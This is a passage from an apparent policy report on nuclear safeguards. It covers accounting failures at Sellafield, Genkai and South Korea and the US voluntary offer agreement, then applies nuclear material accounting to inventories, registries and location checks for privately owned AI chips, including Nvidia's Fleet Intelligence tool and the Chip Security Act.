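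The accounts had shown an early sign of the leak. According to the US Department of Energy, the difference between shippers' and receivers' figures was slightly outside the normal range between July and August 2004, but safeguards staff were not concerned. A sample taken from the cell that August contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, which should have revealed the leak. Livens and Bodel found that different teams were unsure who was responsible for the sampling data, and that a float had stuck in the instrument meant to measure leaked liquid. After a similar leak in 1998, an internal investigation had made 28 recommendations, but the operator kept no formal record of how far it had carried them out.

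The company pleaded guilty to breaching the conditions of its site licence, and a court fined it £500,000. The Independent's *Nuclear firms fined £4m for safety lapses that led to radioactive leaks* reported that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority imposed a penalty of £2 million. Since the authority and the company were both public bodies, that penalty mostly moved money within the state. It still hurt the company, which was bidding for decommissioning contracts and which the government was preparing to sell. The plant could not restart until January 2007, and the 20 months without reprocessing probably mattered more than either sum.

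The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) found that accounting and reporting procedures at Sellafield, including those at THORP, broke Euratom's rules, but it did not find that any material had been lost or diverted. The Commission issued a warning, the mildest sanction. The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* reported that the company had four months to fix the problems and another six to prove that the remedies worked.

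Those deadlines never took effect. They were to run from the decision's publication in September 2006, but the company had already appealed on 27 April, which suspended the sanction, as in the ANF case. The two sides then put the court case on hold and agreed on a programme of improvements, which officials followed through regular meetings. The Commission checked the results on site and repealed the warning in August 2009, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010).

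ANF, which had lost track of three boxes for a week, came under outside administration, while state-owned Sellafield, which had broader failings, received a warning that lasted less than ten weeks. This difference was partly because ANF's uranium had left the country, while Sellafield's had stayed in its building. Public ownership does not guarantee or cause leniency, and two cases are too few to tell whether it played a part here. The slower approach did at least produce changes that the Commission could check.

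The Commission still uses the same power. In June 2021 it warned a nuclear research centre at a public university in Portugal for failing to set up a reliable accounting system (*Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802*, 2021). The centre had three months to report on its remedies.

### The 640 kg missing from Japan's statements

A Japanese government body left plutonium out of a report even though the company that held it knew where it was. In March 2011 Kyushu Electric, a private utility, loaded fuel containing about 640 kg of plutonium into a reactor at its Genkai plant. The reactor was shut for maintenance and stayed shut after the Fukushima accident that month. Two years later the company removed the fuel, which had not been used.

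Japan publishes an annual statement of its unused plutonium through the IAEA. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government body, omitted the Genkai fuel from the statements it sent in 2012 and 2013 because it treated fuel inside a reactor as in use. Kakujoho, a citizens' website on nuclear issues, noticed the gap, and the Japanese press reported it in June 2014.

Japan left the 640 kg out of voluntary statements, which are separate from the accounts it must submit under its safeguards agreement. The omission sounded alarming because 640 kg is 80 significant quantities, but Japanese officials said they had reported the fuel correctly in the required accounts. If so, nothing was missing and Japan had not broken its agreement, so the Board had no case to take up.

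The omission did mislead anyone who relied on the published total. Outsiders discovered it only because they could compare that total with other public information about the reactor. They could not have checked the safeguards accounts this way, because those accounts are confidential.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's case reached the Board. In August 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol came into force, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced about 0.2 grams, enriched to about 10% on average and 77% at most. The government said a small group had done this without its knowledge or permission.

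The institute belonged to the state, and the laser work was one of several lapses. Researchers had also separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s, and the institute had made and used uranium metal that South Korea had not declared. The IAEA had some evidence of the plutonium work before the government disclosed it, because environmental samples it took in Seoul in the late 1990s contained traces.

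The amounts were tiny, with the plutonium coming to less than one ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. But a safeguards agreement covers experiments as well as bomb-sized stocks, and both enrichment and plutonium separation are routes to a weapon. South Korea had promised to declare all its nuclear material, so its obligation applied even if, as claimed, nobody had authorised the work.

In November 2004 the Board called the failures a matter of serious concern. It also noted that the quantities were small, that South Korea had cooperated and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not report South Korea to the Security Council. In 1992, by contrast, it had informed the Council about roughly 0.1 grams of plutonium that Romania had separated under its former dictatorship, even though Romania's new government had invited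 the inspectors in.

Quantity therefore cannot explain the difference. The word "shall" in the Statute binds the Board only once it has found non-compliance, and its members can avoid making that finding. Their leniency may encourage other governments to confess, but it may also lead those governments to think that a cooperative state with powerful allies can expect to escape a referral.

South Korea changed its own system too. The centre that did the technical work for its national safeguards had been part of the same research institute. The government moved the work out and in 2006 set up a separate body for it.

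### Deterrence, honest error and collusion

The owners of the plants and the people who first noticed each problem were as follows.

| Case | Owner of the operator | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| NUMEC, 1965 | Private | Government officials and the company, while closing a contract |
| ANF Lingen, 1990 | Private | Staff at the parent company |
| Millstone, 2000 | Private | The operator, while checking its records |
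| South Korea, disclosed 2004 | State | The IAEA, from samples, for the plutonium; the government disclosed the laser work |
| THORP, 2005 | State | The operator's safeguards staff |
| Genkai, 2014 | Private | A citizens' website |

Routine IAEA inspections did not uncover any of these problems. The agency was not responsible for checking the accounts at NUMEC or Millstone, so those two cases are weak evidence of how well it inspects. Together, the cases suggest that an inspection system benefits when many people can notice a mistake, including customers and members of the public.

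Deterrence depends on early detection, and detection was often late. The Lingen boxes turned up within a week, but the THORP leak lasted at least eight months, and South Korea did not acknowledge its plutonium experiments for about two decades. A scientist who expected to be caught within a month might not have begun those experiments.

Punishment matters less in these cases because most of the people involved were careless, and careless employees don't weigh the risk of a fine. Sanctions can still make managers pay for a second check or a better instrument. But harsh treatment of honest mistakes could teach companies to hide them. ANF Lingen reported its error within a day and still received a severe sanction. Excusing every mistake, however, would give thieves an easy alibi, since a stolen drum and a mislaid one look the same in the accounts. Requiring prompt reports, and punishing late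 or false ones more heavily than the original mistake, would partly address both concerns.

Collusion between a company and its government is harder to deal with, because the IAEA usually relies on the government to question the operator, correct the reports and impose penalties. A colluding government can file false reports that match the company's false records and leave the company unpunished. The IAEA then needs evidence that neither controls, such as its own measurements or environmental samples like those from Seoul.

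None of these cases proves collusion. The suspicion that American officials tolerated a diversion from NUMEC remains unproven. South Korea's scientists worked for the state, so outsiders could not easily test the government's claim that it had not known about their work. Paragraph 19 partly avoids the need to establish what a government knew, because the Board can act when the IAEA cannot verify that no material was diverted. But Board members must still be willing to confront a government.

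The record also leaves out undetected diversions. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, by a Euratom official (Kilb, 2015), credited the Commission's legal powers with ensuring that no major diversion had been detected since 1958. Those powers may well have deterred some people, but the record would look the same if diversions had gone undetected. A plant's accounts can easily miss the loss of a significant quantity, and Iraq's secret programme did not appear in any accounts.

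The known cases probably overrepresent honest operators too. ANF and Millstone's owner reported problems they could have tried to conceal. The public knows the details of NUMEC's accounts because Congress asked for an audit and the government later released it. A company that falsified its books with official help, in a country that does not publish audits, would be much less likely to appear in the table.

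## The United States' voluntary offer: many facilities listed, few selected

The missing uranium at NUMEC and the lost fuel rods at Millstone were problems for American officials alone, because the NPT does not require a nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards. The United States later accepted safeguards under a voluntary offer agreement, INFCIRC/288. The government decides which civilian facilities are eligible, and the IAEA chooses among them. In 2025 the list of eligible facilities covered 256 companies and other licence holders. The IAEA had chosen four of them, and it makes no routine inspections at any of these.

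### An offer to foreign competitors

By late 1967 the unequal treatment of industry had become a serious obstacle to the NPT negotiations. Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty. On 2 December President Johnson separately promised that, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could apply them to all nuclear activities in the United States except those with "direct national security significance". The United Kingdom made a similar offer two days later.

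The American government was openly making nuclear weapons, so nobody expected the offer to reveal whether it was. According to the agreement's preamble, the purpose was to encourage countries to join the treaty by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history published with the text, credits the American and British offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries. The department had an interest in that conclusion, but West Germany and Japan also publicly stressed the offers' importance.

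The United States and the United Kingdom together had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting all of the two countries' facilities would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the agency fully inspect only plants of advanced design and plants that were sensitive in international competition, and Italy, Japan and West Germany agreed. The IAEA carried out few inspections in the United States partly because the countries that the offer was meant to reassure had favored limiting them.

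The IAEA's Board received the agreement in September 1976 and approved it by consensus, and the United States and the IAEA signed it in Vienna on 18 November 1977. The Senate received it in February 1978 and gave its unanimous consent on 2 July 1980. President Carter ratified it on 31 July, and it entered into force on 9 December 1980, 13 years after Johnson's promise.

### The government's list

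The government reviews each civilian facility and leaves out any connected with activities of direct national security significance. The Secretary of State then submits the Eligible Facilities List to Congress, which can disapprove it. The first list, in 1980, had more than 200 entries. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018), the latest published version of the part that covers licensed facilities, has 249 entries.

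| Type of facility | Entries in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Commercial power reactors, operating or shut down | 113 |
| Power reactors under construction or planned | 12 |
| Research and test reactors | 30 |
| Stores for spent fuel | 75 |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication plants | 7 |
| Enrichment plants | 1 |
| Other research, medical isotope and storage sites | 11 |

The total makes the offer look bigger than it is. A power station often appears twice, once for its reactor and once for its spent fuel store. One entry is Idaho State University's five-watt reactor, and several others are power reactors that nobody has begun to build. Only eight entries are plants that convert, enrich or fabricate nuclear material in bulk, where accounting is hardest, and just five of those were operating in 2018.

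The government can also list only part of a site. At Westinghouse's fuel plant in South Carolina, it excluded the areas used for a project to make rods that produce tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. At Global Nuclear Fuel's plant in North Carolina, it excluded work on laser enrichment. Yet the Watts Bar power reactors in Tennessee, which irradiate the tritium-producing rods, are on the list with no stated exclusion. The government decides whether an activity has "direct national security significance," and the IAEA has no right to appeal.

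The United States can also remove a facility from the list or move nuclear material from a listed facility to an unlisted one. It must notify the IAEA but does not need permission. Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors check that material stays in peaceful use. In the United States, they check only that any withdrawal of material from safeguards complies with the agreement, which allows withdrawal for weapons.

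### What the IAEA selects

A facility can be selected under the main agreement or under a protocol that took effect with it. Under the main agreement, the facility is subject to full safeguards, including inspections, and the IAEA must follow the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. Without that rule, an American company might face easier inspections than its foreign competitors. Under the protocol, a company describes its plant, keeps accounts and submits reports, but the IAEA does not carry out routine inspections.

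The protocol was a compromise over fairness. Australia and other countries wanted every eligible facility to bear some of the burden, even if inspectors never came. The IAEA feared that hundreds of sets of accounts would overwhelm its staff, so the negotiators let it decide how many to receive. The agency also has to respect the US government's duty not to discriminate between American companies in similar positions. If inspectors went to one fuel company year after year, its American competitors would have the same advantage over it that Johnson had promised American firms would not have over foreign ones.

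In early 1981 the IAEA chose two commercial reactors and a fuel fabrication plant for full safeguards. *National Safeguards System Operations at a Bulk-Handling Facility* (Sanders, 1981) reports that inspectors checked their first physical inventory in the United States at the end of that March, at a plant that handled low-enriched uranium. Until 1988 the agency rotated its choices, selecting a different fuel plant and two power reactors about every two years. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial plant that made fuel for American power reactors, under either the agreement or the protocol.

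The rotation addressed the original complaint fairly well, because German industry had worried most about espionage in fuel fabrication and processing. The IAEA also selected a government centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, in August 1983. For two years, IAEA inspectors could enter the plant's cascade halls without warning, as they could at European plants under the new compromise. The Department of Energy then cancelled the project, shipped out the nuclear material and took the plant off the list.

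In 1993 President Clinton offered to put material that the military no longer needed under safeguards. This gave the agreement a second purpose, to show that the United States would not put the material back into weapons. Highly enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington State came under safeguards as a result.

Five facilities were under selection around 2020, according to *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations*, a presentation by Hanks, an NRC analyst. Only K-Area Material Storage, a government plutonium store, was under the main agreement. The other four were private plants under the protocol: Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico and the fuel plants of Westinghouse, Framatome and Global Nuclear Fuel. Framatome's plant is in Richland, Washington, where staff discovered the boxes from Lingen in 1990.

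Four licensees out of 256 is less than 2%, but these were four of the five bulk plants in operation on the 2018 list. The IAEA therefore receives accounts from most of the listed plants where measurement errors are large, but it cannot make its own measurements of the uranium there.

According to the NRC's web page *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last reviewed on 2 December 2020, the IAEA had inspected 12 licensed facilities since 1980. The rotation in the 1980s covered three facilities every two years, which would account for about that many, so most of the inspections probably took place in that decade.

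### How selection binds a company

The IAEA sends its choice to the US government, and the NRC then notifies the company in writing. The company's duties come from Part 75 of the federal energy regulations (eCFR, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, 2026), which largely follows the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153. In 1981, Sanders, who worked for the NRC, prepared a table for foreign officials that matched the model agreement's provisions with the American rules.

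After the company fills in the IAEA's design questionnaire, the United States and the IAEA negotiate the facility attachment. The NRC must give the company a reasonable opportunity to take part in drafting the attachment and to comment before the government agrees to it. This gives an American licensee a clearer right to be heard than INFCIRC/153 gives any company.

The NRC then amends the company's licence to include what the two sides have agreed. If the company refuses, the NRC can impose the amendment by order. A selected company therefore has to comply, even though the offer is voluntary for the United States. If it breaks the rules, it risks a court injunction, a civil penalty, or the suspension or loss of its licence, and a deliberate violation can be a crime.

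An NRC employee must stay with inspectors throughout their visit. The company may not admit anyone until the NRC has confirmed the person's credentials. If someone claiming to be an inspector arrives unannounced, the company must telephone the NRC within an hour. These rules give inspectors less freedom than the IAEA expects elsewhere, although Part 75 also states that nobody should delay them.

### From the plant to Vienna

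Suppose Urenco's plant in New Mexico ships enriched uranium to Westinghouse's fuel plant in South Carolina, and the IAEA has selected both. Urenco must report the shipment by the end of the next working day. Westinghouse must report what it received within ten days of delivery. Both send their figures to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), the national database of nuclear material.

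The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, runs NMMSS, and the NRC helps pay for the part that covers private companies. Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree describe how it works in *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*. Software first looks for basic errors, such as a wrong code or format. Analysts then check the figures by hand and contact the company if something does not make sense. They also reconcile a plant's books with its physical inventory from time to time.

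NMMSS compiles the accepted data into the three reports the IAEA requires, and the government sends them to the agency. The IAEA can then compare Urenco's shipment with Westinghouse's receipt. But once Westinghouse makes the uranium into fuel and sends it to an American power station, the IAEA can no longer follow the material, because the agency has not selected any power stations.

A selected company must also send the NRC a complete inventory report within 30 days of starting a stocktake, answer questions about its reports within 20 days, and telephone at once if it loses more material than its licence allows. It must give at least 20 days' notice before preparing a shipment to any American facility that is not on the eligible list. The government, and through it the IAEA, learns from this notice that material is about to leave the facilities open to safeguards.

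Companies that the IAEA has not selected also report to NMMSS, because the NRC's domestic rules require it. Selection therefore mostly changes who else sees a company's data, and adds some related procedures. NMMSS processes more than half a million records and produces nearly ten thousand reports a year. Under a separate arrangement, the United States also tells the IAEA each month about its imports and exports of nuclear material. It also accounts to its trading partners for material they have supplied on condition of peaceful use. Rubenstone and colleagues note that private companies hold most of this material.

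### Keeping secrets on the premises

A company can ask the NRC not to send particularly sensitive information to the IAEA. It must make the request when it submits the information, identify the document or passage, and explain its reasons in full. A request to withhold the document from the public does not cover the IAEA.

The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate, and considers the IAEA's duty to protect secrets. If it agrees, it chooses a place where inspectors can read the document. The company must keep the document until its licence ends or the plant leaves safeguards. The NRC can also withhold information from the IAEA completely, but only where the agreements permit it.

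Companies appear to make little use of this arrangement. In its 2025 paperwork estimate, the NRC estimated that four companies would each spend 12 hours a year looking after documents of this kind, and it expected no new requests.

### What it costs

The NRC has to estimate how much work its rules create. The NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, from 2025, counts 780 hours a year for each of the four selected licensees to keep the required accounts and procedures. That is roughly two fifths of a full-time job. At the NRC's rate of $317 an hour, it comes to:

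780 × $317 = $247,260 per company

The total for everyone covered by Part 75 is 3,234 hours, or $1,025,178, a year. About $20,000 of that is for six licensees in U.S. Caribbean territories, such as Puerto Rico, which are covered by a separate agreement. The NRC estimates that its own reviews cost another $164,206. It expected the IAEA to select one more licensee within three years, which would add roughly $250,000 if that company needed as many hours as the others.

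These figures leave out much of the work, because the NRC counts design questionnaires and standard accounting forms separately. None of the four companies has to interrupt production for routine inspections. The figures use the hourly rate the NRC charges for its own staff rather than what the companies pay theirs. Even so, a quarter of a million dollars is a small expense for a company that runs an enrichment or fuel plant. The cost of full safeguards for such a company today is harder to estimate, since no private American plant is under them.

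### The Additional Protocol, consent and warrants

The United States signed an Additional Protocol in 1998, and it took effect in 2009. The protocol applies to places that the IAEA has never selected, including some with no nuclear material. Companies and institutes send their declarations through a system run by the Department of Commerce and update them by 31 January each year. About 30 of the NRC's licensees together file some 180 reports.

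The American protocol keeps most of the model's wording but adds a national security exclusion. The government can refuse to apply any part of the protocol that would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to related places and information. Companies can say in advance where inspectors would need managed access, for example to protect a trade secret. Inspectors need the US government's authorisation to take environmental samples, whereas in a non-nuclear-weapon state the protocol gives them a right to do so.

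Inspecting private premises also raises a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. A fuel plant has to accept inspections as a condition of its licence, but a machine shop that makes centrifuge parts may have no nuclear licence that the NRC could threaten to revoke.

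Congress dealt with this in the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006. Before a visit, American officials must ask for the consent of the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge, who may refuse for any reason or none. If that person refuses, the government can ask a federal judge for an administrative search warrant. It must explain in a sworn statement why the protocol covers the place, what the inspectors will examine and how long they expect to take, and promise that the inspectors will do no more than necessary.

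The statement must also justify the choice of that place. The government can show probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that a declaration is wrong or incomplete. Or it can show that it chose the place under a general plan with neutral criteria, much as a tax office might audit a random sample of firms. If the statement meets these requirements, the judge must issue the warrant promptly.

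The law makes one exception, for cases where the protocol requires access within two hours or less. Officials may then enter without consent or a warrant as far as the Fourth Amendment allows, a limit Congress left to the courts to determine.

These rules protect owners from arbitrary searches, but they could slow the IAEA. The protocol normally gives a state 24 hours to arrange a visit, and an owner could use up much of that time by refusing consent and making the government apply to a judge. If the judge refused the application, the United States would have to choose between obeying its own courts and keeping its promise to the agency. Any country with similar constitutional rights would need to plan for that conflict. Most AI developers and data centre operators, like the machine shop, hold no licence that obliges them to admit inspectors.

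### The other nuclear-weapon states

The British agreement took effect in 1978, the French in 1981, the Soviet in 1985 and the Chinese in 1989. The United Kingdom followed the American model and offered its whole civilian industry, apart from exclusions for national security. France, the Soviet Union and China offered only the facilities or material they chose to put forward. All five states now also have Additional Protocols, which vary in content.

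The state owns or controls nearly all the main nuclear companies in France, Russia and China, so those governments can usually instruct them as an owner as well as a regulator. The United States is therefore the best example of a nuclear-weapon state that has to bind private firms.

France also differs because Euratom checks its civilian material whether or not the IAEA has selected a plant, so a French fuel company faces regular international inspections that an American one does not. The United Kingdom was in the same position as France until it left Euratom's system at the end of 2020. It then brought a new agreement with the IAEA into force and had its own nuclear regulator run the state system.

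### Fairness, reassurance and verification

Johnson promised that the United States would not ask others to accept safeguards it was unwilling to accept itself. The government kept that promise legally, since the IAEA can choose any plant on a long list and apply its normal procedures there, but the practical burden is far from equal. In Japan, the fuel plant in the earlier example could receive up to about 353 person-days of inspection a year. In South Carolina, under the protocol, it would receive no routine inspections, and its main extra burden would be less than half of one employee's time.

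That matters less than it would if the aim were still to give competitors identical treatment, because the complaint behind the offer is much weaker now. Japanese and European companies have operated under safeguards for half a century, and some of them now own or supply plants in the United States. Urenco and Framatome, both European, run two of the four selected plants, and they are unlikely to press the IAEA for more inspections there.

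The stronger objection is that the system verifies very little. The IAEA receives figures from four private plants and does not routinely measure their uranium, so it would be unlikely to notice an operator's false records. It has no accounts from American power reactors. Even perfect inspections would not prevent the government from using civilian material in weapons, since it can lawfully withdraw the material first. The IAEA's annual conclusion about the selected American facilities covers only a small part of the country's nuclear industry.

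The IAEA has good reason to spend its money on inspections in other countries rather than on more inspections in the United States. Inspections in Japan help show that a country without nuclear weapons is not acquiring them. The United States already has thousands of nuclear weapons, and other governments would learn almost nothing about that arsenal from a count of the fuel at a reactor in Illinois. Theft from an American plant would be dangerous, but the NRC is already responsible for preventing it.

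The offer was more useful as a political bargain than as a check. It helped persuade industrial countries to accept a treaty under which the IAEA inspects their entire civilian nuclear industries, and it placed little burden on the United States. It also gave the IAEA access to an advanced centrifuge plant in the 1980s and allows it to monitor some of the plutonium the American military has given up. Inspecting this plutonium does provide useful evidence, because the United States has promised not to use it in weapons again.

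A government that makes such an offer also has to build the means to carry it out. The United States has a list, binding regulations, licence conditions and a national database, so it could put another plant under full safeguards without passing a new law. It is less certain whether the government would welcome many more selections, because nobody has tested that since the 1980s.

### The new enrichment and fuel plants

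American companies are now building the kinds of plant that Australia had in mind in 1971. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy awarded three companies $2.7 billion in January 2026 to expand uranium enrichment. Two of the contracts are for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% U-235. Most current power reactors use fuel below 5%. HALEU needs less further enrichment than that fuel to become weapons-grade, so a plant that makes it would get close attention in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

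Four private projects are furthest along:

- **Centrus** already enriches uranium at Piketon, Ohio. It produced its first 900 kg of HALEU by 2025 and has a $900 million contract to expand, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026).
- **TRISO-X**, a subsidiary of the reactor company X-energy, received a licence in February 2026 to make HALEU fuel in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Nuclear News' *NRC grants license for TRISO-X fuel manufacturing using HALEU* (2026) describes its two planned plants as the first new fuel fabrication plants that the NRC has licensed in more than 50 years.
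- **General Matter** applied in September 2026 to build a $1.5 billion enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and plans to ask for permission to make HALEU in 2027.
- **Global Laser Enrichment** received a licence for another plant in Paducah, which Newsroom America reported on 30 November 2026. The NRC (2026) called it the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant.

None of the four is on the 2018 list, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the government had since listed any of them or that the IAEA had selected one. That absence is weak evidence, because the public record is out of date. The NRC's web page showed the 2019 list as awaiting approval and had nothing more recent. The 256 licensees in the 2025 estimate suggest that the government has updated the list, but the estimate does not name them or the company that the NRC expected the IAEA to select next.

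The public version of the NRC's *Materials License* for TRISO-X contains no condition about IAEA safeguards. The plant may still be eligible, because the NRC adds those conditions only after the IAEA has selected a facility. The government could also list the plants before they open, as the 2018 list included planned reactors that had not been built.

The Paducah laser enrichment plant will be the most revealing case. It is a strong candidate under the criteria the IAEA accepted in 1976 because its design is advanced and commercially sensitive. But in 2018 the government kept laser enrichment work in North Carolina off the list. If it excludes the Paducah plant too, the IAEA cannot select one of the facilities that foreign competitors have most reason to ask about.

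## Counting privately owned AI chips as nuclear material is counted

For accounting purposes, an AI chip is more like a fuel assembly than uranium powder. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so staff can count chips without weighing or sampling them, and the records should match the count exactly. Remote use is harder to account for, because someone in another country can use a chip without moving it from its rack.

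### The books of a data centre

Most parts of nuclear accounting have a plausible counterpart for chips.

| Nuclear accounts | Accounts for chips |
|---|---|
| Material balance area | A data centre, or one locked hall inside it |
| Item | A chip, identified by its serial number |
| Inventory change | A purchase, sale, transfer, failure or scrapping |
| Physical inventory listing | Every chip that staff find in a count, with its model and position |
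| Difference between shipper and receiver | Chips on the seller's invoice that never reached the buyer |
| Material unaccounted for | Chips in the books that nobody can find |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on server racks and cameras at the doors |

Suppose a data centre operator starts the year with 100,000 chips, buys 20,000, sells 5,000 and scraps 3,000. The books show 112,000 chips. If staff find only 111,940, then 60 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap as it might at a fuel plant. Staff can look up in the books which 60 chips are missing, when each one arrived and which rack it was in.

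As with nuclear material, the duty to keep the list would fall on the data centre operator, even if a customer owned the chips.

Scrapped chips would probably be the weakest entry in an operator's accounts, as waste is in nuclear accounts. An operator could record 1,000 working chips as failed and sell them, and they might not stand out among 3,000 real failures. One remedy is to require operators either to keep failed chips until an inspector has tested a sample or to return them to the manufacturer. This would be far easier than measuring plutonium in waste.

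### Krawec's low rating for hardware inventories

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. It considers how complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start.

The counterpart to the physical inventory listing is a "Hardware Inventory Report". An AI developer or data centre operator would confidentially send a central authority a list of all the hardware at a site, including chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand the information.

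Krawec rates two other tools higher. A database of public information about AI, which could include shipping data on chips, gets a high rating because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting by AI developers gets a medium rating because some already publish documents about their models.

The low rating reflects a lack of legal authority, and Krawec considers the inventory itself conceptually sound. The rating may also be too pessimistic about how such a system could begin. Nuclear companies report to a national or regional authority, not directly to the IAEA, and a single government could likewise require chip inventories before any international body existed. The United States imposed accounting rules on private nuclear companies in 1967, 13 years before its voluntary offer agreement took effect. Other countries would have little reason to trust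 a purely national inventory, but the companies would already be keeping the records an international inspector would need.

Krawec's list also includes more than a first inventory needs. Cooling systems and ordinary processors have many uses besides AI, so counting them would add a lot of work for little assurance. Listing only the AI chips would still cover the scarcest component.

### A registry that begins with the chip makers

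Just as full safeguards exclude uranium ore, a chip registry would have to exclude ordinary processors, or it would cover every laptop. American export controls already separate advanced AI chips from others by performance, and a registry could use a similar definition.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating advanced AI chips at one point in time and then monitoring them so that none can leave unnoticed. The count could start at the fabrication plants, since only a few companies make these chips, or with companies' own declarations, backed by inspections.

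The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number, model and first buyer. After that, the buyer and seller would both report every sale, as they do for uranium. If a distributor reported selling 1,000 chips to a firm that never reported receiving them, officials would know where to start asking questions. Smuggling is already a problem. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to American senators that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

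Comparing reports would not catch a buyer who helped the smuggler by confirming a delivery that went elsewhere. Somebody would have to visit the buyer to check for the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install security cameras to check that declared chips stay there. This needs no new technology and could start at once if governments and companies let the inspectors in.

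The inspectors would not have to check every chip. The IAEA's sampling formula, which earlier gave 74 assemblies for a store of 200, also works here. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one gap:

100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) = about 230 chips

If the chips are housed eight to a server and the thief took whole servers, inspectors would have to check about 230 servers, still less than 2% of those in the building. The calculation assumes that inspectors choose which positions to check and can recognise a dummy. It also assumes that the operator has not borrowed chips from another site for the day, so some visits would need to be unannounced or take place at several sites at once.

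### Nvidia's tracking tool

Software can also estimate a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. A busy network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

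The secret key is the weak point because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. For instance, they could use the key in a device near the server while the chip is in another country.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. The tool lets neoclouds verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. The company will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still where they are allowed to be.

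EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking tool uses signal delay and data from the servers to assess a GPU's location.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement gives no start date, no list of chip models and no consequence for a company that refuses. The announcement also omits the total number of Nvidia chips in use, so nobody can work out what share the tool covers. A single very large data centre can hold 100,000 chips.

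Older chips provide weaker evidence. According to Converge Digest, Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips. But attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity and condition, doesn't work on Hopper, the oldest of the three.

Accuracy is also limited. Timing signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported by Voltgrid News. That is usually enough to identify the country, which is what an export control official most needs to know. But it would not reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, and it is much too coarse to show which of two neighbouring buildings a chip is in. A chip's location also does not show who is using it.

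Remote checks therefore seem more useful for monitoring chips between physical counts than for replacing those counts. If 500 chips stop responding, or respond from the wrong region, an inspector knows where to go. The chips may only have lost power, just as a seal on a uranium store may have been broken by accident. Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for such checks should make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic.

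### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would legally require this kind of tracking. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has diverted the chips to a forbidden destination. The requirement would also apply when a foreign owner transfers chips within the same country, so it could still cover chips after they are resold.

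The mechanism does not have to be electronic. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) says the bill lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as one option. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the other options as company attestations and signals that reveal a chip's location. The Commerce Department would choose, so it could require companies to keep something close to a physical inventory listing, or require much less.

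Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, rightly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice. But the wording does not rule out surprise visits like the IAEA's, and the department could still require them.

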